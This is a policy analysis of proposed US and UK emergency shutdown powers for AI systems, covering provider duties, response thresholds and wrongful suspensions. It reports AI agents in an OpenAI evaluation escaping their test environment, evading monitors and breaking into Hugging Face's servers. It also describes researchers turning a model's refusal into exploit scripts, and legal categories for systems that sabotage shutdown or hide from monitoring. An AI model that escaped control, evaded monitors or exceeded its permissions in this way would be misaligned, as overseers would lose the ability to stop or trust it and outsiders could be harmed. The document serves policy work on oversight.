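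The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The department would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and annually after that, so the thresholds could change quickly.

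Within the same 90 days, the department would have to require covered companies to be able to:

- stop a model from producing output,
- end users' access to it,
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and
- shut the whole system down.

Suspending one account is the most useful of these against an ordinary rogue agent, because the company's other customers keep their service. Most API providers can already do it. The duty would matter more for a company whose switch had never been tested, or whose models ran on systems that no central control could reach.

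Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill sets no time limit for the consultation. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down,
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage,
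- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The loss-of-control category has no minimum level of damage, so officials could act before anyone died. But it could also cover a coding agent that deletes a folder against its user's wishes. Many of the 300 incidents that the Loss of Control Observatory counted in July might qualify, and a covered company would have to report each one within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The department would need staff to separate the dangerous incidents from the minor ones.

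An order can be issued only after an incident has happened. This restriction would rarely cause delay with a rogue agent, because evading its monitors already counts as an incident. It would cause more difficulty with a model that has weak safeguards. The bill might not have authorised the June shutdown, although Lieu's office presents it as a remedy for that case also, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Fable 5 had done what Amazon's researchers asked, without killing anyone or sabotaging a shutdown. Officials would have had to argue that helping the researchers was a goal Anthropic did not intend, and that the researchers were not conducting a structured test.

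A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. It would have to do these things "as soon as practicable" rather than within a set number of hours. Homeland Security would then verify compliance through an audit, a site visit or the company's technical data, and report to Congress.

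The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and the petition is denied if no answer comes. A company could therefore be shut down for a week before its petition is denied. Within 60 days of receiving the order, the company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For a company that earned $500 million a year from its model, the maximum fine for defying an order would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue from the model. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its model would earn more each day than the fine. The department can impose these fines only after giving notice and a chance for a hearing, so they deter refusal but can't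 force a company to act immediately. For faster action, the department could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected chair of their caucus on November 18, wants a vote before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

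A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would as introduced stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. Trahan has since circulated an outline that would keep the more protective state laws. The outcome matters because, for the most urgent cases, California and New York set shorter reporting deadlines than the 15 days in Lieu's bill.

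### Would the bill have covered OpenAI's agents?

The sponsors wrote the bill with the Hugging Face break-in in mind, but its text may exclude that case because all four kinds of covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

On a narrow reading, the break-in was entirely part of a test. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI's statement that it "occurred during an internal evaluation". The agents were still trying to pass that evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face. The bill defines a covered company by whether it offers "such technology" to others and how much it earns from that technology, and OpenAI had not released the main model involved or offered it to anyone. OpenAI might therefore be a covered company for the models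 it sells but not for one it keeps in its laboratory.

A broader reading relies on the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires a "controlled environment". The agents left that environment when they reached the internet. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test, and its servers were not part of OpenAI's test. The unreleased model could also be covered, because the definition of a covered AI system depends on development cost and does not mention release. OpenAI's products would arguably make it a covered company, and officials could then treat its other expensive models as covered too. The agents also ran partly on one of OpenAI's GPT models, which Lieu's office identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol.

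The phrase "other structured testing" is a problem for this reading. OpenAI's lawyers would surely argue that if red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, other structured testing could include tests outside one. The government could reply that no test includes breaking into a stranger's servers, and that OpenAI's view would excuse almost any disaster that began as an experiment. It could also cite Lieu's office, which says the bill addresses the problems caused by the OpenAI incident. But the same sentence in the office's announcement refers to future incidents involving a "deployed" model, which supports OpenAI's argument.

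The broad reading better serves the bill's purpose, but the narrow one has strong support in the bill's wording, especially for the unreleased model. Homeland Security could remove only part of the doubt, by using its yearly update to extend the definitions of a covered company and a covered AI system to unreleased models. The bill gives it no similar authority over the definition of a covered incident, so Congress would have to fix the testing exclusion. It could do so by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test without permission.

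The choice of reading would have affected what officials knew and when. A team at OpenAI saw some forbidden internet access around May 26. If that counted as a covered incident, a report would have been due around June 10, a month before the break-in. If the 15 days began only on July 5, when the server takeover was discovered, the report would have come after the break-in, as it would have under California's ordinary deadline. On the narrow reading, OpenAI would not have had to report at all.

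### Does it cover a company that only rents out servers?

A cloud provider that rents a machine to the bookkeeping firm is probably not covered, even if the firm's agent runs on that machine. A company is covered only if it operates the AI system, or a larger system that includes it, and offers that technology to others, and the cloud provider does neither. Modal, whose customer's container served as the agents' base in July, would probably not have had to keep a switch or report anything.

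A cloud provider that also sells access to models could be covered for that part of its business. Amazon, for example, might qualify for any sufficiently expensive model that earns $500 million a year through Bedrock. A small host that runs an open-weight model for one customer would fall far below the revenue threshold.

In the bookkeeping firm's case, Homeland Security could therefore order a large API provider to cut off the agent's model, but the bill would not let it make the cloud company isolate the server, so the upload would continue. The department could try to include cloud companies when it updates the definition of a covered company, but that would stretch a bill about developers' models to cover other people's machines.

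### The British proposal for data centres

In UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment known as NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs from several parties signed it. Sobel prepared it with ControlAI, a campaign group that warns about superintelligent AI and also supports Lieu's bill. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the group's part in the work.

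NC12 would allow regulations giving a minister the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system it hosts, in an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of important computer systems, and that this had created a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could reasonably be expected to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale, significantly weaken national security or cause severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would not have to prove that the AI system had acted on its own, because NC12 also covers people using AI. Responders could therefore act before they knew whether a criminal or a rogue agent was behind an attack.

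The amendment covers preparation in more detail than the American bill. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order and maintain a secure channel for receiving one. They would also have to take part in regular exercises, which could reveal problems such as a missing key or an unanswered telephone before a real emergency. Failing to meet these duties would be a criminal offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing that offence or was about to, officials could close premises or turn systems off themselves. The operator could ask the High Court to cancel or change the requirements, or to award compensation.

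A data centre could reopen only after an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence. Of everything in the two proposals, this requirement best fits OpenAI's premature restart of its tests in early July.

Even so, NC12 would not have applied to those tests. Its definition covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain, or to the operators of essential services. OpenAI's main model was internal, and the attack fell far short of a national catastrophe. The same definition might also exclude an agent that was attacking the electricity grid, if it ran on a private copy of a model on a rented British server. ControlAI would presumably want the power to cover such an agent, so this looks like a drafting mistake.

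| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeping firm's agent | Could reach a large API provider, but not the cloud company | No, because the harm is too small |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Depends on how a court reads the testing exclusion | No |
| The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Doubtful | No, because no important system had been compromised |
| A widely used model attacks the British grid from a British data centre | Only through the model's developer, if US law reaches it | Yes |

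As of June 3, 2026, Parliament's record showed that the Commons had not yet considered NC12. The clause evidently had not given ministers the power its supporters wanted by September, when LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) quoted the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones as saying that the government lacked "clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown".

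In 2025, before Sobel and Clement-Jones pointed out this gap, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that runs the Loss of Control Observatory, called for emergency powers for AI incidents. A dedicated power could be used earlier than Britain's general emergency law if its threshold were lower than the catastrophe threshold in NC12.

### The Lords version and what replaced it

Clement-Jones proposed his own version in the House of Lords in early September, an emergency switch for a model that malfunctions. The government rejected it on September 11. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models at home would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

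That objection is right about an agent running in Virginia. It is weaker against a power to shut down a British data centre being used to attack a British hospital, because stopping the local machine might be enough and wouldn't require turning off AI in general. The better objection is that the data centre's operator would probably comply with a telephone call, so the power would matter only in the rare case where the operator refused or nobody answered.

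The government did not reject all new powers. A week before the government's statement, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs extra AI controls* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. In October the government announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, adds that the government planned to look at reports of near misses, where an agent nearly causes an incident.

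Ministers then proposed a new clause on AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises it for giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Jack Miller, in *Cyber security*, argues instead that the AI clause that MPs debated on November 24 is too narrow. He says it only lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, and leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. When the minister was asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to answer in writing.

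Miller works for HelmGuard, a company that monitors agents, so he has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but he gives a useful example. One of HelmGuard's own agents tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, and HelmGuard's defences stopped it. Because no harm followed, HelmGuard would not have to report the incident to anyone. OpenAI's agents also produced warnings for weeks before they harmed an outsider, which suggests that reports of near misses are the most valuable.

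The House of Lords was due to consider the Commons' changes on December 7. The government's general position has changed little. On December 6, Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* quoted the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, arguing that Britain could lose access to foreign developers' models if it made legal demands on them. This is a reason for caution about inspecting American laboratories, but it has less force against asking a data centre in Slough to keep a tested off switch, because the operator can't easily relocate the data centre.

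### Duties on providers

The main alternative is to improve the companies' own response instead of giving a minister the decision. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that a large organisation runs thousands of connected models and services and can't shut them all down to stop one agent. It says the organisation should know which credentials and network paths each agent can use, and be able to revoke any one of them without disturbing the rest. The executive says that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented the year's incidents, because they came from bad configuration and poor monitoring. That is a fair point about the first escape, but an outside power to keep OpenAI's tests switched off might have prevented the second.

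Five duties on providers would help.

**Each provider should have a contact who answers at any hour.** NC12's secure channel comes closest, but it is for ministers calling data centres. Victims and other providers also need to reach someone, and that person must have the authority to suspend a customer. The evidence for this duty is indirect but fairly strong. OpenAI's three main alerts fell on weekends, and Amazon accepts abuse reports by form or email instead of through an automated channel. A large cloud company can easily afford a night shift. A host with five employees would need to share one with other hosts, or let a larger company isolate its machines in an emergency.

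Neither NC12 nor the American bill sets a maximum response time for providers. Since 2022, the European Union has required hosting companies to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an official order. If an authority has never sent a company an order before, it must normally explain the procedure to the company at least 12 hours in advance. This delay is a good reason for authorities to make first contact with providers before an emergency.

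A one-hour limit would be harder to meet for agents than for terrorist videos, because anyone who opens such a video can recognize it, while an upload of client files may be a backup. Providers should therefore be required to make a decision within the hour, and to isolate the machine temporarily if the evidence is good but incomplete. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works in a similar way, though the September incident shows that staff may not follow a written limit.

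The cloud company learns of the upload at the bookkeeping firm at 2:30. If it isolates the server at 3:30, about 67 of the 200 gigabytes will have been uploaded and the rest will be safe.

**Warnings between providers.** The British bill would require data centre operators and several kinds of digital service provider to warn customers who were probably harmed by an incident. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that this warning comes after the provider's full report to the regulator, which is due within 72 hours. The warning may help a customer change its passwords, but it comes too late to stop an agent that is moving between hosts. Providers could also warn each other directly, sending just the addresses, the time and the relevant logs. Sharing information helped companies contain Conficker, though slowly.

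An agent could get a rival's server suspended by sending a fake warning in the name of Amazon's abuse team. Business Quarter reports a survey, from a company that sells email software, in which 46 per cent of British adults had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. Providers face the same difficulty. They should exchange contact details and digital signatures in advance, so the person on duty can check a warning quickly.

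The law could protect a provider that suspends a customer in good faith from the customer's claims for lost business. American copyright law similarly protects a host that takes down material after a complaint, provided the host notifies the customer and, in most cases, restores the material if the customer properly objects. The protection would add little against ordinary cloud customers, because contracts such as Amazon's already exclude most of these claims. It could matter more with large customers, who may negotiate better terms, and for a host that fears being sued if it acts on a rival's warning. Legal protection might also have persuaded the registries that wanted a court order against Conficker to act sooner.

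**Rapid notice to government.** The British bill would require a first notice to regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of a company becoming aware of a qualifying incident, including some serious compromises that have not yet disrupted a service. The deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act is 15 days. The British duty would also apply to some companies that host agents, as well as to model developers. Notice within 24 hours could help with an agent that spreads for several days, or with a takeover like the one OpenAI discovered on July 5, if officials can act on it.

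These duties would do little about a hostile host, which would ignore them, or a developer that refused to stop its own system. They would also be hard to enforce well, because if a regulator fines providers for every slow response, providers will suspend more innocent customers to avoid fines.

### Graded response

Responders have several options short of shutting a model down. The AI Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security consider requiring a graduated set of measures: slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. Moving to a backup or an earlier version could let a hospital that schedules operations with a model keep working while engineers investigate the newest version. But the earlier version might have the same fault, and someone must have kept it ready.

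All these measures act on the model, so none would stop the bookkeeping firm's upload. A useful scale for agents would also include measures that act on the machine, such as blocking its traffic, and on its credentials.

Responders also need to know when to move from one measure to the next. Gruetzemacher divides loss-of-control incidents into severity classes, and the Institute for Security and Technology has a scale from 0 to 5. Such scales can help an engineer on the night shift and a minister agree on how serious an incident is, but each level must also specify who acts and how soon, or they may agree and still do nothing.

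The choice of threshold is harder than the choice of scale. The institute placed the Hugging Face break-in at level 2, so a government power that began at level 4 would not have applied. Waiting for 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would be worse. Damage is a poor guide in the first hours because an agent that has just gained administrator rights may not have harmed anyone yet. Escalation should depend on what the agent can do next. There is good reason to move up a level if the agent copies itself to another host, obtains new credentials or interferes with a monitor, and responders can often confirm these actions faster than they can estimate losses.

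China's general emergency system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes basing the prevention and warning phases for AI on the kind of safety policy that frontier developers already publish, in which tests for dangerous abilities trigger measures chosen in advance. This would prepare a company for a model that is becoming more dangerous, but it would help less with an agent that misuses abilities the developer already knew about, as OpenAI's hacking agents did.

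### Which part of the response would get faster

The proposals act on different parts of the response time.

| Part | Proposals most likely to shorten it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Warnings between providers, reports of near misses | Someone has to notice the first sign |
| Attribution | Warnings that include addresses and logs | An agent may use a stolen account |
| Decision | Night staff with authority, a maximum response time, protection from liability; a government order if the owner refuses | A deadline can force a wrong decision |
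| Execution | A duty to keep a working switch, equipment and drills in data centres | Commands already running elsewhere |
| Verification | The audit in the AI Kill Switch Act, the review before restarting in NC12 | Copies that nobody has found |

The standing duty to have a shutdown switch is a precaution that adds little burden for companies that already have one, but it would not have saved much time in 2026, because OpenAI could shut its tests down quickly once it decided to. The duty would be more useful at companies with less practice, and drills are the best way to identify them.

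A government order would speed up the decision at a company that refuses to act, potentially by days, but it could only delay a company that is willing to act. The American bill requires a determination and consultation with two other senior officials before anyone issues an order. The law could prevent this delay by stating that a company must not wait for an order before stopping its own agent. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor NC12 includes such a rule.

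Warnings and near-miss reports could save the most time, because detection took up nearly all of OpenAI's response time in July. They are also the least certain to work, because their readers may misjudge them, as OpenAI's responders misjudged the June alert.

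## Wrongful shutdowns and abuse of the power to stop

Laws that make it easier to stop a rogue agent also make it easier to stop someone who has done nothing wrong. A wrongful shutdown is a suspension or shutdown that proves unnecessary, mistaken or improperly motivated. Providers suspend customers every day and automate many of the decisions, so some mistakes are inevitable. Governments rarely order shutdowns, but one order can affect every user of a model, and an official can issue it for improper reasons.

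### Suspended by mistake

Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, is a Google Cloud customer. On May 19, 2026, an automated action at Google wrongly suspended Railway's account. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC, and its engineers found the cause nine minutes later. They filed an urgent ticket, reached their account manager at Google and had the account back at 22:29. But restoring the account did not restore the disks, machines and network, and the outage lasted about eight hours.

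The suspension also affected programs that Railway hosted on Amazon's cloud or on its own machines. These kept running, but nobody could reach them once the stored network routes expired, because the system that supplied new routes was at Google. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that Railway has 3 million users and that they couldn't retrieve their backups during the outage. Google had given no public explanation by then. A suspension can therefore disrupt customers for a full working day even if the provider reverses it within 20 minutes.

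Railway could call an account manager, but the Argentine financial technology company Belo got only an email and a link to a Google Form when Anthropic suspended more than 60 of its accounts on April 17, 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), the email didn't say which rule Belo was accused of breaking. Employees lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other software. Belo's chief executive complained on X, and Anthropic restored the accounts after 15 hours. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) attributes the suspension to Anthropic's automated safeguards.

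Complaining in public may be the quickest way to appeal a shutdown. *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning* (Seuros, 2025) describes the closure of a developer's account that July and 20 days of asking AWS support whether the data still existed. An AWS employee got in touch two days after the article appeared, and AWS restored the data. In *AWS Restored My Account*, the developer credits the employee rather than the publicity, but the employee had read about the case on the developer's blog.

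Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how often an API provider wrongly bans accounts. From January to June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous half-year. About one appeal in ten succeeded. The overturned bans were under 0.4 per cent of all bans, but the true error rate is probably higher, because only about 3.5 per cent of banned users appealed. Applying the one-in-ten rate to all bans would give 1.14 million mistakes, which is surely too many, because people who know they broke the rules seldom appeal. Anthropic promises to answer appeals as soon as it can but sets no deadline.

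### An Indian refinery and European sanctions

In July 2025 Microsoft deliberately suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner backed by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Nayara owns about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. On July 18 the European Union included its refinery in a round of sanctions over Russia. Microsoft, an American company, then cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging accounts and access to data stored on Microsoft's cloud. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

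Sources disagree about when Microsoft cut off Nayara's services. Reuters' sources, cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*, give July 22, while Rediff (2025), whose parent company supplied Nayara's replacement email, gives July 28. Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services on the morning of July 30, before the hearing. The court noted that the immediate complaint was resolved and let Nayara return if the problem recurred, so it never had to decide whether Microsoft had interpreted the sanctions correctly.

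Nayara was also cutting production at the time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes that to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The documented harm from Microsoft's decision was therefore to Nayara's communications and data.

Lawfare calls the case an awkward precedent for Europeans, who worry that Washington could switch off their cloud services. To reassure them, Microsoft says in *One year on* (2026) that its contracts with European governments now oblige it to contest in court any government order to suspend cloud operations in Europe. That promise would not have helped Nayara, which is in India and says it lost its services because of Microsoft's reading of the law.

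### Was the June order justified?

The US government had serious arguments for its order of June 12, 2026, which took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. According to Rozenshtein, the White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a bypass that made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. On this account, the order was a last resort. An official told Axios that the government was treating other companies' models differently because none had reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic had also said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards. Officials who believed what Anthropic and Amazon said had good reason not to wait for a court.

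But the evidence was thin, and the government kept it private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) points out that the government published neither its letter nor its reasons. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who obtained the underlying research from Anthropic, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked for a security review. Fable refused. They then asked it to fix the code and, in several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argues that defenders do this every day, and that a model unable to do it would be worse at defence.

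Anthropic later reported that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit that Fable had produced. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but officials could easily check the claim by running the same request through those models. They could not have done this on June 12, but they could have done it within a few days. The controls stayed in force for 18 days, so the government's delay in lifting the order is harder to defend than its speed in issuing it.

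The order also affected far more people than the foreign nationals it named, since every customer lost both models. Amazon's bypass was a way around Fable's safeguards, which had little bearing on Mythos, whose vetted users were already allowed to do such work. (Officials had a separate worry about who some of those users were.)

Many of the people who lost access were defenders. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, and companies were using it to find flaws in software before attackers did. *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google told the administration it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Nobody has counted the flaws that went unrepaired as a result, so the size of the harm is unknown. Two weeks later, the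 government accepted the point and let Anthropic restore Mythos to some defenders, an exemption officials could have written into the original order. Fortune (2026) describes the recipients as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies.

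### Was it punishment?

Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that one of two such designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and an appeals court upheld the other in September. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which has similar abilities, and quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether security concerns or "something else" drove the decision.

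This doesn't prove that the June order was punishment. A different department issued it, after a specific report from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if Anthropic did. Amazon also sells competing models, but no source offers evidence of a commercial motive. The government also lifted the order fairly soon. Still, the August ruling shows that it was reasonable to suspect the government's motive, and nobody outside the administration could test that suspicion while the reasons for the order were secret.

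An order can intimidate other companies whatever its motive. One person familiar with the events told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" from now on. A lawyer quoted anonymously by Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would volunteer for government testing if it thinks the results are inaccurate and the consequences drastic. Losing that cooperation would be serious, because a government can stop a rogue agent early only if the company that first sees the warning signs is willing to share them.

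Four members of Congress from both parties sent the Commerce Secretary twelve questions on June 18. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the technical evidence and asked whether the department had tested comparable models by the same standard. They also asked who could restore access, by what criteria and by when. A good emergency law would have settled most of these questions before anyone used it.

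### Emergencies that outlast their cause

Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2021) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The emergency powers are probably not the cause of all of that increase, because countries declare emergencies when they are already in trouble and some leaders declare them with bad intentions. The finding is a reason to be cautious about emergency powers, but it doesn't show how much harm they do.

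In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties kept renewing the emergency for more than four decades. The expiry date has little effect because the person who holds the power also decides whether to keep it.

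France gave that decision to its parliament, with only somewhat better results. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency and within weeks used the new powers to put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest ahead of a climate summit. Parliament extended the emergency six times. It ended after almost two years, once milder versions of several of the powers had become ordinary law.

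An AI shutdown power could widen in similar ways, for example if officials applied it to more kinds of system each year. The terms of a settlement can also outlast the order that led to it. The June controls are gone, but Anthropic's promises to give the government early access to new models, staff and computing power have no stated end date. Anthropic presents them as an extension of voluntary work it was already doing, and some may be good for safety. But it was in a weak bargaining position when it made them, because the government was still deciding whether two of Anthropic's most valuable products could return to the market.

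### How sure does a responder need to be?

A responder who waits for certainty will usually act too late, and one who acts on every alarm will do great damage. A simple calculation helps to place the line. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the harm that acting now would avoid, and C the cost of a wrongful shutdown. Waiting costs p × L on average, and stopping costs (1 − p) × C. Stopping is therefore better if

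p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

In a hypothetical case, an agent may be about to do $50 million of harm. Suspending its account would cost $2 million if the alarm were false, so suspension is justified if the probability that the alarm is correct exceeds 2/52, or about 4 per cent. Shutting the model down for all customers would cost $500 million if the alarm were false, so that probability would have to exceed 500/550, or about 91 per cent.

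An abuse team can use the same formula to decide how to respond to weak alerts. In the earlier example of a cloud company with a million accounts, under 1 per cent of the loose detector's alerts were correct. With $50 million at stake, that is too few to justify suspending an account, but enough to justify throttling the account or isolating a machine if a mistake cost less than about $450,000. About a third of the strict detector's alerts were correct, which is more than enough to justify a suspension.

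The formula leaves out several things, including that withdrawing a whole model cuts off innocent customers even when the alarm is real. It counts C only when the alarm is false. If those customers lose the full $500 million either way, the condition becomes p × L > C, and no level of certainty can justify causing $500 million in losses to avoid $50 million of harm. The threshold for the single account hardly changes.

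Responders can pause a model for an hour while they investigate. If an 18-day shutdown costs $500 million and the cost builds up evenly, one hour costs about $1.2 million, which lowers the threshold from 91 to about 2 per cent. In Railway's outage, however, a short suspension caused a long failure, so a pause is cheap only if the provider has practised restarting.

The formula handles irreversible harm poorly. A company can repay stolen money, but nobody can make leaked medical records private again or undo a death. A responder may reasonably act below the threshold to prevent such harm if the stop is easy to undo. However, a wrongful shutdown can also do permanent harm, for instance if a hospital depends on the model.

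The formula is also easy to abuse. If an official claims that $50 billion is at stake, the threshold for the $500 million shutdown falls to about 1 per cent, which almost any rumour could meet. Someone other than the person who wants the shutdown should therefore check the estimate of L as well as the evidence for p. In June, Anthropic mainly disputed L, arguing that withdrawing Fable avoided very little if attackers could get the same help from other models. It is drafting a scale for grading bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the first criterion is how far a bypass takes someone beyond the tools they already have. An agreed scale could have shortened the argument in June.

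### What safeguards cost in time

Most safeguards against a wrongful shutdown can come after it. The times in the table are rough estimates for a responder who has prepared.

| Safeguard | Delay if required before the stop | Can it follow the stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Minutes if each agent has its own identity, hours if not | Partly: a responder can stop broadly and then release the innocent |
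| Automatic expiry | None | The responder sets it at the start, and it takes effect later |
| Second approver | Minutes if someone is on duty, hours if not | Yes, for a stop that is easy to undo |
| Written reasons | A minute for two sentences, days for a full account | Yes, except for the two sentences |
| Independent review | Days | Yes |
| Compensation | None | Yes |

Narrowing the scope of a shutdown is worth a short delay because it prevents harm that the other safeguards can only shorten or repair. But if the agent is already uploading files, the responder should isolate the whole server and work out afterwards which programs were not involved.

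An expiry date on a shutdown order does not delay the shutdown. The default should favour the person who was shut down, so the service resumes unless the order is renewed within, say, 72 hours. The American and French emergencies suggest that a court or another independent body should decide on renewal. A dangerous agent could restart if that decision came late, so the law could allow one short extension while a request is pending.

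A second approver is most useful before a large action. A night-shift engineer should be able to isolate one machine without a second approval. When software flags many accounts for suspension at once, as Google's did in May, a few minutes of review by a colleague could prevent an eight-hour outage. Approval by a second official in the same government is a weaker check. Several senior officials took part in the June decision, but none had the job of arguing against it.

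Written reasons let the target of a shutdown reply. Two sentences naming the rule and the suspicious activity would have told Belo what to contest. A provider may have to withhold details that would help a criminal, but it can give them to a reviewer. Customers also need their records to appeal, so they should still be able to read their logs and download their data during a suspension when that is safe. Anthropic already lets banned users on its individual plans export their data.

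Independent review is too slow to complete before an order takes effect, but it can happen much faster than it did in June. Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. Both bills described earlier allow a court challenge, but neither requires a judge to review an order within days. A reviewer with the necessary clearance could examine secret evidence within 48 hours while the order stayed in force.

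Compensation makes the responder bear some of C, which contracts now leave mostly with the customer. But if a provider has to pay for every mistaken suspension and pays nothing when it lets a rogue agent run, it will hesitate too long. A fairer rule would excuse providers that had reasonable evidence and restored the service promptly, and make providers pay if they ignored an appeal. When a company follows a government order that turns out to be wrong, the government should pay.

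### Pressure without an order

Some people prefer to leave shutdowns to providers because a company can't prosecute anyone or declare an emergency. A customer suspended by one provider can also try a competitor, whereas a government order can bind every company in the country. But officials can also get a provider to suspend a customer without issuing an order.

In the spring, a telecommunications company lost access to Mythos after an informal government request. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean company, had ties to China. Herrera and Nolan report that some news accounts identified the company that lost access as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. The suspicion may have been right, but because officials had only made a request, the company had no order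 to challenge and no published finding to answer.

A company that refuses such a request can lose more than its government contracts. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could hinder the sale. A small host has fewer lawyers and even less reason to fight for one customer. To outsiders, a suspension under such pressure looks like any other enforcement of the terms of service. A formal order is more frightening, but a court can strike it down because it has an author, a legal basis and a date.

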